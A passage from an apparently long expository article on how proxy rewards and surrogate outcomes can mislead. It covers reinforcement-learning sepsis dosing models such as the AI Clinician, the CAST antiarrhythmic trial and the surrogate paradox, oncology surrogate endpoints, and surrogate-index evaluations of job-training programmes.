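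*Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (Festor, Jia and colleagues, 2022) gave the same system an even higher estimate, valuing its original policy at 99.5 and the doctors' at 0. If the paper used the 2018 scale, 99.5 means that at most one patient in 400 would die under the policy, and 0 means that half died under the doctors' care. The real 90-day death rate in the 2018 training hospital was about 19%.

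Gottesman and colleagues caught a similar error by working out the highest possible score. With their discount of 0.95 per block and a typical stay of 13 blocks, a policy under which nobody died would score about 50. But one common method, which simulates patients from the estimated transitions between states, scored their learned policy at about 70. To reach that, every patient would have to survive and leave intensive care in less than half the usual time.

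Komorowski and colleagues checked their model's transitions by simulating 2.5 million patient histories, and got a death rate of 22.47%, compared with the real rate of 22.5%. But the simulated patients received the doctors' doses. The match shows that the model reproduces ordinary care, which is much easier than predicting what would happen under doses that doctors seldom gave.

### When the sickest patients get the most treatment

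Gottesman and colleagues' learned policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Nearly all of those patients had received aggressive treatment, and many had died, so every dose in the records looked bad. The algorithm had almost no data on very sick patients who went untreated, and it recommended an option that doctors had rarely or never tried. This is confounding by severity, as in the earlier example of severe and mild patients, but here the records included measures of severity, and the problem was how the algorithm used them.

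Liu and colleagues traced part of the bias to how patients were grouped into states. Ordinary clustering put patients in septic shock, who had dangerously low blood pressure, into the same states as patients who weren't in shock. Doctors had given the two groups very different doses of vasopressor. Liu and colleagues then built states from the combinations of measurements most closely related to treatment and outcome. Doctors' doses varied much less within the new states.

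That is a sensible repair, but it can only use information in the record, and it didn't remove all the odd results. In the repaired model, the doctors' policy scored no better than giving every patient no vasopressor and almost no fluid. This is probably because the scores still reflect the fact that healthier patients need less treatment. It is far less likely that intensive-care treatment for sepsis does nothing on average.

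Importance sampling can also overrate withholding treatment, for a different reason. When Gottesman and colleagues used it to score a policy of never giving fluid or vasopressors, that policy appeared to beat all the others. The only patients whose care matched it were those whose doctors had never needed to give them either treatment, and most of them survived.

Jeter and colleagues, who criticised the AI Clinician, also found that a zero-drug policy outscored the doctors in most of their runs. In their reply, Komorowski and colleagues agreed that the zero-drug policy's score comes from the healthiest patients, but argued that the AI Clinician is different because it recommends more vasopressor than doctors gave. In the other hospitals, patients received vasopressors 17% of the time, and the AI Clinician would have given them 30% of the time. This is good evidence that the system hadn't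 simply learned to withhold treatment, but it doesn't show that the patients whose treatment matched its recommendations were as sick as everyone else, which the score depends on.

The second piece of evidence for the AI Clinician was that patients whose doses were close to its recommendations had the lowest death rate, and deaths rose as the doses moved further away in either direction. Gottesman and colleagues drew the same graph for their own learned policy, for a policy that picked doses at random and for one that never treated anybody, and got a U-shaped curve each time. Doctors give the largest doses to the sickest patients, and most recommended doses are small by comparison, so a big gap between the real dose and almost any recommendation is a sign of a very sick patient.

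### Reasons that never reach the record

Some causes are missing from hospital records. *Unifying Cardiovascular Modelling with Deep Reinforcement Learning for Uncertainty Aware Control of Sepsis Treatment* (Nanayakkara, Clermont and colleagues, 2021) found that its system consistently recommended vasopressors for patients close to death. Doctors had given them only about 40% of the time, and much less often in the last ten hours. One explanation is that families, after talking to the doctor, often decide to stop extraordinary measures, and the training data didn't include those decisions. A system trained on records in which vasopressors stop and the patient then dies may wrongly attribute the death to stopping the drug. This error favours more treatment, while confounding by severity favours less. Developers therefore can't correct for both by shifting every recommendation in the same direction.

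Hidden causes bias estimates more when there are many decisions. *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding* (Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues, 2019) gives an example, to which we add numbers here. Suppose a treatment has no effect. Half the patients are robust and will all live, and the other half are frail and will all die. Doctors can tell which patients are robust but don't record it, and they treat robust patients in 59% of blocks and frail ones in 41%. The difference is modest in a single block, but a patient treated in all 18 blocks is 512 times as likely to be robust as frail. Importance sampling would estimate that 99.8% of patients would live if always treated, when the true figure is 50%. Adding more patients would not correct the error.

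Namkoong and colleagues propose *sensitivity bounds* as a partial answer. Someone first sets a limit, Γ, on how far the hidden cause could shift the odds of a doctor's choice (2 in the example above). The method then finds the worst and best scores a policy could have within that limit. If one policy's worst score is above another's best, hidden causes of that size can't have reversed the ranking.

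They tested this on simulated sepsis patients, because a policy's true value can be known only in a simulation. In this one, giving antibiotics at the start was better, and a hidden cause with Γ = 5 affected the doctors' decision to give them. The new bounds ranked antibiotics first for any assumed limit up to 5.6, while a simpler bound did so only up to 1.75.

The method works this well because it assumes that the hidden cause affects a single decision and that researchers know which one. That is plausible for antibiotics on arrival, but much less so for vasopressors, which doctors adjust for days and may stop at a family's request. Estimation also became difficult beyond about ten decisions, while the AI Clinician's histories have up to 18. Doctors or other experts also have to choose Γ, because it can't be estimated from the data.

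### Staying close to what doctors do

Gottesman and colleagues recommend limiting a learned policy to actions that doctors often take, which leaves more patients to check it against. The AI Clinician had a loose version of this limit. Komorowski and colleagues report that doctors had chosen the recommended action more than 5% of the time in 513 of the 750 states, and they present this as a safety feature. It does rule out bizarre doses, but 5% agreement is far below the 80% in the calculation above, and agreement was even lower in the other 237 states. Sun and Tang used a stricter training method that blocks any action whose estimated probability under the doctors' policy falls below a threshold.

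A system limited to common doses can recommend a good dose only if doctors already use it often. The limit doesn't remove confounding either, since doctors may give a common dose mainly to patients who were going to recover anyway. It is also a considerable drawback if the purpose of training on outcomes is to correct mistakes that experts share. The system can learn which of the doctors' habits work best, but if nearly all doctors make the same mistake, the records contain almost no examples of the alternative.

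### Adding rewards along the way

Another fix is to give the system some reward before the patient's outcome is known. Riachi and colleagues point out that a reward based only on survival makes credit assignment harder and increases the number of records needed for training. They also explain when an extra reward leaves the best policy unchanged. Suppose each state has a score Φ, and the extra reward for moving from state s to state s′ is γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). If the score at the end of every history is zero, these rewards, after discounting by γ, add up to minus the score of the starting state. No dose can change that score, so the best policy stays the same, and with a well-chosen Φ, training can find it from fewer records. Rewards of any other form may change which policy is best, and Riachi and colleagues name two sets of sepsis studies whose rewards don't have this form.

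Liu and colleagues trained a model to predict each patient's risk of death from her current measurements, and rewarded the treatment system whenever that risk fell over four hours. This is close to the safe form, but they gave no such reward for the last step, so the system would keep the points for a patient's improvement even if she then died. With the extra reward, the average fluid dose it recommended fell from 485 to 419 ml per block, and the share of doctors' actions it rejected fell from 69.9% to 64.0%, so its advice moved closer to normal practice. That may be an improvement, but agreement with doctors can't be used to test this, because the system is meant to find their mistakes.

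Festor and colleagues retrained the AI Clinician with expert judgement built directly into the reward. They defined four hazards, such as leaving a patient with very low blood pressure almost untreated, and subtracted 30 points from the reward whenever one occurred. The retrained policy chose a hazardous action at 18,929 of 984,269 decision points, compared with 20,079 for the original policy and 21,489 for the doctors.

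That makes the system safer only if the experts were right about the hazards. When blood pressure was below the experts' cut-off, doctors gave no vasopressor and little or no fluid 54% of the time. Festor and colleagues suggest that some of those doctors may have accepted a low reading because the patient was otherwise fairly well. If those doctors were right, the penalty trains the system to advise against sound decisions.

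### What happened at the bedside

None of these estimates can replace trying the advice on patients. Komorowski and colleagues said in 2018 that the AI Clinician would need clinical trials, and Festor and colleagues still described the original version as a proof of concept in 2022. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023) presents an interface that lets doctors explore patient histories alongside the system's recommendations.

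In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023) gave 86 intensive-care doctors 16 cases each on a computer. When the doctors saw the AI's suggestion, their fluid doses shifted by an average of 90 ml an hour from those prescribed without it. Adding an explanation made no clear difference. No patient received any of these doses, so we can't tell from the study whether the shift was a good thing.

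Nagendran and colleagues also mentioned an "ongoing prospective evaluation" of the AI Clinician. In May 2026, Nguyen, Krishtopaytis and colleagues reviewed AI-guided fluid treatment, including reinforcement learning, in *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*. They found that most of the evidence was still retrospective and called for prospective validation. Tools that detect sepsis have progressed further. Five American emergency departments introduced a system that combined automated monitoring with specialist nurses and remote consultation, and the share of patients who received every required step of early care rose from 68.4% to 78.3%. However, the study only compared what staff did before and after the change, and detecting sepsis is a different task from choosing doses.

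Randomised trials have tested something close to the AI Clinician's average advice, which was to give less fluid and more vasopressor. Nguyen and colleagues describe a trial in emergency departments that compared less fluid and earlier vasopressors with more fluid, and found similar death rates. Another, in intensive care, found that restricting fluid didn't reduce deaths. Neither trial tested the AI Clinician, whose advice varies from patient to patient. But if this average change in treatment doesn't save lives, nearly all of the predicted benefit has to come from tailoring doses to individuals. The ANDROMEDA-SHOCK-2 trial gives some support for tailoring. In one arm of the trial, doctors gave extra fluid only to patients whose circulation responded to it, and patients in that arm needed organ support for less time.

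A randomised trial of the AI Clinician, like the one researchers have run on an AI consultant in Kenyan clinics, wouldn't need to be very large to check the original claim. If following the AI Clinician's advice cut deaths from 16.4% to 8%, a trial with about 250 patients in each group would have a better than 80% chance of detecting the difference. Detecting a more believable fall of two percentage points would take about 5,000 patients in each group, still fewer in total than the 17,083 admissions in the training records. Doctors who ignored some of the advice would dilute the effect, so a real trial would need more patients.

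## Heart-rhythm drugs: an early measure that improved while deaths rose

Cardiology has a well-documented case of the problem that led Komorowski and colleagues to avoid proxy rewards. In the 1980s, doctors gave some heart-attack survivors drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats. The drugs did suppress them, but in a large randomised trial, patients on the drugs died at more than twice the rate of patients on a placebo.

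### Why irregular beats seemed a good proxy

Many people who survive a heart attack later have *premature ventricular beats*, extra beats that start too early in the heart's lower chambers. Patients often don't notice them, but Maloney (1989) points out in *Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* that survivors with frequent premature beats had a higher risk of death, regardless of how well their hearts pumped. Sudden death often results from a breakdown of the heart's rhythm, so it was reasonable to hope that a drug that suppressed premature beats would also prevent the fatal breakdown.

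The proxy was also convenient, because a portable recorder can show within days whether a drug has reduced a patient's premature beats, while a study of deaths needs many more patients and much more time. In 1982 the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute began a pilot study that compared four drugs with a placebo in 500 patients. According to Veeva's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*, a copy of the later trial's registry record, the pilot was too small to show whether any of the drugs affected deaths. If each group had 100 patients, the death rates in the later trial imply three or four deaths on the placebo and about eight on a harmful drug, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

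US regulators had approved two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, for life-threatening rhythms and for some patients with symptoms. Maloney reports that doctors also commonly used them to suppress benign premature beats, and that more than 200,000 Americans were taking one or the other by April 1989.

### The trial

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) recruited heart-attack survivors who had at least six premature beats an hour and few or no symptoms. Doctors first tried encainide, flecainide or moricizine on each patient to see whether one of them suppressed the beats. According to the trial's *Preliminary report* (1989), 2,309 patients had entered this stage by 30 March 1989, and a drug had suppressed the beats in 1,727 of them. The investigators then randomly assigned these patients to an active drug or a placebo.

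So the trial compared death rates only among patients whose early measure had already improved, which should have favoured the drugs. Pratt and Moye, in *The cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial*, considered the result especially surprising because these patients had only a moderate risk of dying from a rhythm disturbance. The table combines the preliminary figures with the final count from NEJM Journal Watch's *Final Report CAST Study* (1991). Average follow-up was ten months in both.

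| Encainide and flecainide | On the drug | On placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Arrhythmic deaths and non-fatal cardiac arrests, preliminary | 33 of 730 (4.5%) | 9 of 725 (1.2%) |
| All deaths, preliminary | 56 of 730 (7.7%) | 22 of 725 (3.0%) |
| All deaths, final | 63 of 755 (8.3%) | 26 of 743 (3.5%) |

The final figures amount to one extra death for about every 21 patients treated. The institute stopped the encainide and flecainide arms in April 1989.

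The investigators continued with moricizine in a second trial, CAST-II, and this time they also used a placebo in the early stage, when doctors were looking for a drug that worked. In the first trial, patients who died during that stage were never included in the random comparison. *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1992) reports that CAST-II also ended early, partly because too many patients died in their first two weeks on moricizine. In the longer phase, there were 49 arrhythmic deaths or cardiac arrests on the drug and 42 on the placebo, according to the American College of Cardiology's *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial II* (2010), a difference that could easily be due to chance.

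### The surrogate paradox

A *surrogate* is a proxy that researchers use to estimate a treatment's effect on a later outcome. *Surrogate measures and consistent surrogates* (VanderWeele, 2013) discusses the *surrogate paradox*, in which a treatment improves the surrogate and patients with a better surrogate have better outcomes, yet the treatment makes the outcome worse.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose that 70 of 1,000 heart-attack survivors would die within a year without treatment, and that premature beats would cause some of those deaths. A drug that suppresses the beats prevents 20 deaths but triggers a fatal rhythm in 50 other patients, so 100 die instead of 70. The drug causes this harm without increasing premature beats, so measuring the beats shows only the benefit.

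Suppose instead that premature beats are harmless. Half the patients have a large scar in the heart muscle, and 12% of them will die. The other half have a small scar, and 2% of them will die. Frequent premature beats occur in 80% of patients with large scars and 20% of those with small ones. Among the 500 patients with frequent beats, 50 die (10%), compared with 20 of the 500 others (4%). The beats predict death only because scars cause both. Suppressing the beats saves nobody, and if the drug also triggers a fatal rhythm in 30 patients who would have survived, deaths again total 100.

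This is confounding, as in the hospital records, and by itself it can make a useless drug look good. The drug increases deaths only if it also does harm by another path, as it does here, or if suppressing the beats is itself dangerous. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* lists another possibility, raised by VanderWeele: the people whose surrogate improves with treatment may not be the people whose outcome depends on the surrogate. For example, a drug might suppress only the harmless beats. Statisticians have worked out conditions that rule out the paradox, and the job-training case in California depends on similar assumptions.

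With either invented drug, 100 patients die, so a count of deaths can't show which explanation is right. The CAST investigators still didn't know the mechanism after their final analysis. The explanation matters for the next drug, because a safer way of suppressing the beats would save lives only in the first example.

The CAST data contain some evidence of confounding. Across the two trials, patients whose beats were easy to suppress had a 41% lower risk of arrhythmic death or cardiac arrest than those whose beats were hard to suppress, and the risk was still 34% lower after adjusting for other differences. Patients with healthier hearts may both respond better to the drugs and live longer. A model trained on ordinary records with this pattern could easily have predicted that suppressing the beats saves lives.

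### What a model would have recommended

Suppose a developer in 1988 had rewarded a model whenever the patient it advised had fewer premature beats a week later. The drugs had already suppressed these beats in every patient randomised in CAST, so this reward would have favoured treating all of them. A reward of 1 for survival and 0 for death would have favoured the placebo, with an average of 0.965 compared with 0.917 for the drugs.

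Adding other early measures to the reward probably wouldn't have helped much, because patients in the two groups had similar rates of fainting, heart failure, chest pain and repeat heart attacks. A reward for fewer premature beats could also have kept the model from recommending a better treatment. Maloney notes that beta blockers, another class of heart drug, had improved survival in such patients, apparently for reasons unrelated to suppressing premature beats.

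Specialists' ratings would have been a weak safeguard. In a survey of American cardiologists before the CAST results came out, about half of respondents treated patients like these with rhythm drugs, although their most common first choice was a beta blocker. A model trained to agree with the half who treated would have recommended treatment, sometimes with encainide or flecainide. If raters had split evenly, RLHF would not have changed what the model had learned from text.

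Cardiologists knew these drugs could be dangerous. In *How the university cardiologist treats ventricular premature beats* (1985), 98% of the 65 respondents had seen a rhythm drug worsen a patient's arrhythmia. But doctors would find it hard to learn from their own patients how often this kills. At CAST's rates, a doctor with 50 such patients would expect about two deaths in ten months without the drugs and four with them, and any of the four might have died of heart disease anyway.

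The trial's results can also mislead when doctors apply them too widely. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* accepts that the warning against flecainide was justified for patients with a previous heart attack and a weakened heart, but objects that doctors extended it to other heart conditions, such as thickened heart muscle, without direct evidence. A model trained on CAST's deaths could also extend the warning to patients for whom there is no direct evidence.

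### How well early measures predict survival

Cancer researchers have studied surrogates more systematically, because they use them so often. MedPath's *Phase 3 Oncology Trials Rarely Demonstrate Meaningful Survival and Quality of Life* describes an analysis of 791 late-stage trials, 63% of which used a main measure other than survival or quality of life. A common choice is *progression-free survival*, the time until a patient's cancer grows or the patient dies. *Overall survival* is the time until death from any cause.

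A surrogate can predict which patients will live longer without predicting which treatments will help them do so. To test whether it predicts treatment effects, researchers compare each treatment's effect on the surrogate with its effect on survival across many randomised trials. R² is the share of the variation in survival effects that the surrogate effects account for. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* (Buyse, Saad and colleagues, 2022) gives the R² values below. The last column is √(1 − R²), the fraction of the spread in survival effects that remains once we know the effect on the surrogate.

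| Surrogate and setting | Trials | R² | Spread remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progression-free survival, advanced colorectal cancer, older treatments | 10 | 0.98 | 14% |
| Disease-free survival, early HER2-positive breast cancer | 8 | 0.85 | 39% |
| Progression-free survival, advanced colorectal cancer, later analysis | 22 | 0.46 | 73% |
| Complete response, operable breast cancer | 12 | 0.03 | 98% |

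*Complete response* here means that no cancer remains after drug treatment given before surgery. Patients who achieved it relapsed, progressed or died at less than half the rate of other patients. But whether a treatment produced more complete responses barely predicted whether it delayed those events. A developer who checked the proxy only by comparing patients would have wrongly concluded that it was a good way to judge treatments.

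The drop from 0.98 to 0.46 in colorectal cancer shows why a proxy shouldn't be validated once and then trusted indefinitely. Buyse and colleagues suggest that better treatments became available for patients whose cancer had progressed, which weakened the link between progression and death. Doctors can also weaken a proxy by acting on it. If they give stronger treatment to patients who respond poorly at first, a drug with fewer early responses may lead to the same survival as one with more.

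More recent results are also mixed. A systematic review from October 2026, *Clinical endpoints in trials of metastasis-directed therapy in oligometastatic cancer*, compared effects on progression-free survival and overall survival in 18 randomised trials of treatments aimed at a small number of secondary tumours. The two effects had a correlation of 0.80, or an R² of 0.64. The review estimated that a treatment had to cut the rate of progression or death by more than about 21% before one could expect it to lengthen life.

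*A framework to evaluate surrogate endpoints at the trial level* reviewed 18 meta-analyses in colorectal cancer and found a median R² of 0.92 for disease-free survival, 0.55 for progression-free survival and 0.33 for tumour response. *The strength of association between surrogate end points and survival in oncology* (2015) looked at 65 reported correlations across cancers and classed 52% as low (0.7 or less) and 23% as high.

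So early measures often predict survival poorly. A low correlation usually means that treatments that improve the early measure have unpredictable effects on survival, many of them perhaps close to zero. None of these correlations measures how often a treatment improves an early measure but increases deaths, as encainide and flecainide did, so they don't show that many treatments do this.

### The cost of waiting for deaths

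Some surrogates have proved reliable. Disease-free survival, the time until cancer returns or the patient dies, is one of the better ones, probably because recurrence is a major step towards death from an early cancer. Buyse and colleagues also count metastasis-free survival in localised prostate cancer as a success. In advanced prostate cancer, *Radiographic progression-free survival as a surrogate endpoint for overall survival* found a moderate relationship across 11 trials, with an R² of 0.65 or 0.78 depending on the method.

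A good surrogate can show years sooner whether a drug works. In HER2-positive breast cancer, Buyse and colleagues estimate that it takes about six years for 20% of patients to relapse or die, but 13 years for 20% to die. If a drug would save 1,000 lives a year, waiting the extra seven years to approve it would mean 7,000 more deaths. Delay can also be deadly when a trial finds harm. Maloney explains that the institute announced CAST's findings through the press because informing doctors first would have taken months, and more patients might have died as a result.

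But when regulators see only the surrogate, they can't tell which drugs will save lives. Suppose ten drugs improve it. Two would each save 1,000 lives a year, seven would do nothing and one would kill people. Approving all ten early would save a net 1,000 lives a year if the harmful drug killed 1,000 people a year, but would cause a net 1,000 deaths a year if it killed 3,000. The argument for acting early therefore depends on how common and how severe the harmful cases are, which the correlations don't measure.

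Using surrogates may also save less time than it seems. *Uncertain magnitude of benefit of early second-generation androgen receptor antagonist treatment* cites an analysis that found they saved relatively little time. It also cites a review in which only 14% of cancer-drug approvals based on surrogates were later supported by evidence of longer survival. The 14% may understate the benefits, because some follow-up is too short and patients in the comparison group may switch to the new drug.

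A surrogate can also fail with a new kind of treatment. Buyse and colleagues list relapse-free survival as a good surrogate in melanoma after surgery, but MDedge's *RFS failed as endpoint in adjuvant immunotherapy trials* describes a meta-analysis of 15 immunotherapy trials in melanoma and other cancers that found it wasn't a strong surrogate. This is a problem for a model meant to discover better advice, because the more its advice differs from past treatments, the less we can learn from those treatments about whether the surrogate will still predict the outcome.

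US regulators may approve a breast cancer drug early if it produces complete responses, but they require evidence of long-term benefit before giving it full approval. AI developers could similarly train on the early measure first, then retrain when data on deaths and survival times arrive. They would still need to assign some patients at random to go without the treatment, for comparison.

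## Job training in California: predicting nine years from eighteen months

The doctors who prescribed encainide relied on a single early measure, which missed the harm the drug did. Researchers can improve on this by tracking several early measures and using data on earlier people to decide how much each should count. Economists do this with a *surrogate index*, a prediction of the late outcome from several surrogates. Their early estimate of a treatment's long-term effect is the average prediction for people who got the treatment minus the average for people who didn't.

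*The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) sets out the method and tests it on a job-training programme in California. Nine years of results already existed, so the researchers could check whether the first eighteen months were enough to predict them. If the method is reliable, a developer could reward a model's advice on careers or policy years sooner, using a prediction based on what happened to other people instead of on raters' opinions.

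### Two sets of records

The method needs two groups. The first took part in an experiment, so researchers know who got the training and how everyone did early on, but they don't yet know the late outcome. The second comes from other records, which contain early results and the late outcome but needn't show who got the training. Researchers use the second group to learn how early results predict late ones, then use that relationship to predict the first group's late outcomes.

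In the simplest version, the estimate is a weighted sum:

late effect = (effect on surrogate 1 × weight 1) + (effect on surrogate 2 × weight 2) + …

The effects come from the experiment, and the weights come from a regression on the second group's records.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a programme raises early employment by 6 percentage points and early quarterly earnings by $300. In the second group, each extra point of early employment goes with 0.5 points more long-run employment among people with the same early earnings. Each extra $100 of early earnings goes with 0.4 points more long-run employment among people with the same early employment. The index therefore predicts a long-run employment gain of 6 × 0.5 + 3 × 0.4 = 4.2 points.

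The weights replace researchers' informal judgement. According to Athey and colleagues, researchers often play down early results that aren't statistically significant and decide for themselves how much the others matter. With an index, people still choose which early results to record and which late outcome to predict, but they don't choose the weights.

### Three assumptions

The first assumption, *unconfoundedness*, is that nothing influenced both who got the training and the results, apart from background facts the researchers recorded and adjusted for. Random assignment satisfies this assumption.

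The second assumption, *surrogacy*, is that trained and untrained people with the same early results and background have the same late outcomes. This fails if the training also affects late outcomes in ways the early results don't capture. Suppose the programme in the example persuades some people to leave college for a job, which eventually lowers employment by 3 points. The true effect is then 4.2 − 3 = 1.2 points, but the index still predicts 4.2. If leaving college lowered employment by 5 points instead, the programme would reduce employment while the index predicted a gain, as in the surrogate paradox.

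Researchers couldn't discover this from the two groups, because neither set of records shows both who was trained and what happened to them later. Athey and colleagues prove that their assumptions can't be tested with data of this kind. Researchers can, however, add surrogates. If they had recorded college enrolment, the index could have included the cost of leaving. Athey and colleagues give the example of an advertiser who predicts purchases from clicks. Clicks may predict purchases well for informative adverts, but a clickbait advert gets clicks from people who have no interest in the product. Recording how long visitors stay on the site would show much of the difference.

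Surrogacy can also fail because the people whose early results improve are unusual, a worry VanderWeele raised about surrogates in medicine. The World Bank's *Using a Surrogate Index to estimate long-term treatment impacts* describes a wage subsidy for young women in Jordan. Some women always work, some never do, and some work only while an employer gets the subsidy. Suppose, using invented numbers, that these groups are 20%, 50% and 30% of the women. The subsidy then raises employment at age 23 from 20% to 50%. In older records, with no subsidy, only the women who always work had jobs at 23, so nearly all of them were still working at 30. An index based on those records would predict a lasting gain of about 30 points, but the true gain after the subsidy ends is zero.

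The third assumption, *comparability*, is that people with the same early results and background have the same late outcomes in both groups. The World Bank article gives an example where this would be doubtful: testing job training in Guatemala and using social security records from Mexico to predict its long-term effects. Old records can also make the assumption doubtful. To predict nine years ahead, researchers need records that began at least nine years ago, and an early job may have led to more lasting work then than it does now. The index therefore still depends on feedback that took years to arrive, and assumes that the people it came from are a good guide to people today.

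### The test in Riverside

Greater Avenues for Independence (GAIN) was a programme that helped welfare recipients in California find work. In the late 1980s MDRC, a research organisation, ran a randomised trial of it in six counties. Riverside County became famous for the largest effects on earnings. Its staff encouraged people to take any job they could find, while other sites put more effort into training.

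In Riverside, the trial compared 4,405 people in the programme with 1,040 who weren't eligible for its extra services. Over the next 36 quarters, the programme raised the average employment rate by 6.4 percentage points and average quarterly earnings by $249.

Athey and colleagues used Riverside as the experiment and set aside its long-term results. For the second group, they used 13,725 people from the trial's sites in Alameda, Los Angeles and San Diego, and ignored which of them had been in the programme. The surrogates were employment, earnings and welfare receipt in each early quarter. For comparison, they calculated a naive estimate, which assumes that the average effect so far will continue for all nine years.

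| Quarters of results used | Naive estimate (points) | Surrogate index (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 10.4 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 |
| 24 | 8.5 | 6.4 |

With six quarters of results, the index came within 0.3 points of the true effect of 6.4, while the naive estimate was nearly double the true effect. For earnings, the index predicted an effect of $239 a quarter, and the naive estimate was $327.

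The naive estimate was wrong because the programme's effect faded. The published averages imply that the employment gain was only about 2 percentage points in the last six quarters. The index allowed for this because early employment only partly carried over into later years at the other three sites as well.

The test is a little easier than it sounds because the nine-year average includes the first six quarters, which account for about 2 of the 6.4 points. But for the other thirty quarters alone, the index implies an average gain of 5.0 points, close to the true gain of 5.3.

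### More precise than the outcome itself

The index also gave a more precise estimate than the real nine-year results. Athey and colleagues say it reduced the standard error for employment by 35%, the same gain in precision as having 2.4 times as many participants. The estimates they report suggest a larger reduction, from 1.2 points to 0.6.

A prediction can be more precise than the measured outcome because over nine years people fall ill, move house and have children, and most of this has nothing to do with the programme. The index gives everyone with the same background and early results the same predicted outcome, so these later events don't add noise. That would be very useful for training AI, since noisy grades caused much of the difficulty with investment advice.

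The precision depends heavily on surrogacy, though. Athey and colleagues calculate that, in the Riverside data, assuming surrogacy cuts the best achievable standard error to a third of what it would be otherwise. If the assumption is false, the index gives a biased estimate, even though its standard error is small.

Since they had the full data, Athey and colleagues could check the assumptions directly. To test surrogacy, they compared programme and control participants in Riverside who had the same background and early results. When the surrogates covered only the first quarter, people in the programme still did 5.2 points better over the nine years, so the surrogates missed most of the effect. With six quarters, the difference was 0.4 points and no longer statistically significant.

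The comparability assumption failed its test. Among people with similar surrogates over the first six quarters, employment over the nine years was 1.1 percentage points lower in Riverside than at the other sites, a gap that chance alone would rarely produce. The index still did well, possibly because the gap was similar for everyone. If the predictions are too high by the same amount for people in the programme and people outside it, the error cancels when researchers subtract one average from the other. The error biases the estimated effect only if it varies with the early results.

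Without the surrogacy assumption, the data are compatible with any effect on employment from −18.6 to +12.4 points. Without the comparability assumption, the range is −7.6 to +19.4. The estimate therefore depended heavily on these assumptions, and in a real application nobody could test them until the late outcomes arrived.

The test was favourable in other ways. Athey and colleagues could see that six quarters were enough because they knew the actual nine-year result. Someone who had stopped after three quarters would have predicted 4.2 points. The two groups also came from the same state, years and programme, whereas a developer would usually have to use less similar records. But the sites differed considerably in their participants and in what they offered, so the test involved more than predicting a site's results from its own data. According to the World Bank article, an earlier version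 of the study built the index in Riverside instead, and it seemed to work for the other three sites too.

### Nine more trials

Athey and colleagues propose building a library of indices that have matched long-term results in past studies, so that researchers don't have to assume surrogacy each time. *Estimating long-term treatment effects without long-term outcome data* (Bernard, Lee and Wang, 2023) tests the method more widely, on nine long-running randomised trials in development economics. It compares estimates made with different surrogates, prediction methods and sources of records with each trial's real long-term result.

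The index underestimated positive long-term effects by 0.05 standard deviations on average. For a yes-or-no outcome that half of people achieve, that is 2.5 percentage points, which would make a modest effect look like no effect. Bernard and colleagues suggest that this happened because the surrogates were incomplete and the predictive models were biased. But the index's standard errors were on average only 52% as large as those from the real outcomes.

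By a rough calculation, the index gives a more accurate estimate than the real outcomes would in a simple trial with two equal groups and fewer than about 1,200 people. The expected squared error of an estimate is its squared bias plus its squared standard error. If the index's bias is always 0.05 standard deviations, it has the smaller error whenever the standard error from the real outcomes would be above about 0.06. For larger trials, waiting for the real outcomes would be more accurate.

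The most important question for training a model is whether the bias is the same for every kind of advice. A model could still learn which programme was best if the index underestimated them all equally. Bernard and colleagues found suggestive evidence that the bias was smaller for simpler interventions, in which case a model trained on the index would underrate complicated ones relative to simple ones. They also found no sign that the bias was smaller where the index predicted individual people's outcomes more accurately. Cancer researchers had the same problem with complete response, which helped identify the patients who would do better but was a poor guide to which treatments were better.

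### When the benefits come late

Early results are likely to mislead when a programme has to make people worse off before it makes them better off. For example, participants in Job Corps, an American programme for disadvantaged young people, spend time in training when they could be earning. Hung and Chen (2026), in *The Proximal Surrogate Index*, tried to predict the programme's effects in the fourth year from earnings and employment in the second and third. They randomly split the participants in a randomised trial into two groups, so the groups were comparable by design.

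| Effect in year four | Real outcomes | Surrogate index | Hung and Chen's correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly earnings | $15.30 | $7.05 | $16.43 |
| Share of weeks employed (points) | 2.87 | 0.80 | 3.50 |

The index showed less than half of the gain in earnings. Its estimate for employment wasn't statistically significant, so an official who relied on the index might have closed a programme that worked.

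Hung and Chen's explanation is that ability raises both early and late earnings, so in ordinary records low early earnings predict low later earnings. But a trainee may have low early earnings because she is spending her time in class, and the index gives her a lower score as if she were less able.

Their correction uses two background facts, a high-school equivalency certificate and English as a first language, as indirect evidence of ability. The corrected estimates are close to the real ones, but their standard errors are more than twice the index's. The method also assumes, implausibly, that having English as a first language has no separate link with fourth-year earnings once early earnings, ability and other background facts are accounted for. The evidence that surrogacy failed is also fairly weak, because the programme's remaining effect on earnings was only just statistically significant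 (p = 0.045).

Still, the contrast with Riverside is worrying for training an adviser this way. Riverside told people to take any job, which raises early employment almost by definition. A model rewarded with the same sort of index for both kinds of advice could easily learn to recommend taking a job now over training first, even where training was better in the long run. The early reward would then reinforce a mistake that many people already make.

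An index can also make a programme look too good. *Estimating the Long-Term Effects of Novel Treatments* (2021) considers records in which early success leads to further investment. Suppose welfare offices used to give childcare to people who found work quickly, and the childcare helped them stay employed. In the records, the whole benefit would seem to come from the early job. If each extra point of early employment predicted 0.5 points of long-term employment, but 0.2 of that came from childcare, then a new programme that raises early employment by 6 points would seem to add 3 points in the long run. Without the childcare, it would add 1.8. The paper's proposed correction for this credit-assignment error is to estimate the effects of the later investments separately and subtract them.

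### Moving to a better neighbourhood

The people whose results arrive first are sometimes the ones a policy helped least. The Moving to Opportunity experiment offered randomly selected families in high-poverty housing projects vouchers to move to lower-poverty neighbourhoods. *The Impacts of Neighborhoods on Intergenerational Mobility*, a later research presentation, cites early experimental studies, from 2001 to 2011, that found no significant effect of moving to better areas on economic outcomes.

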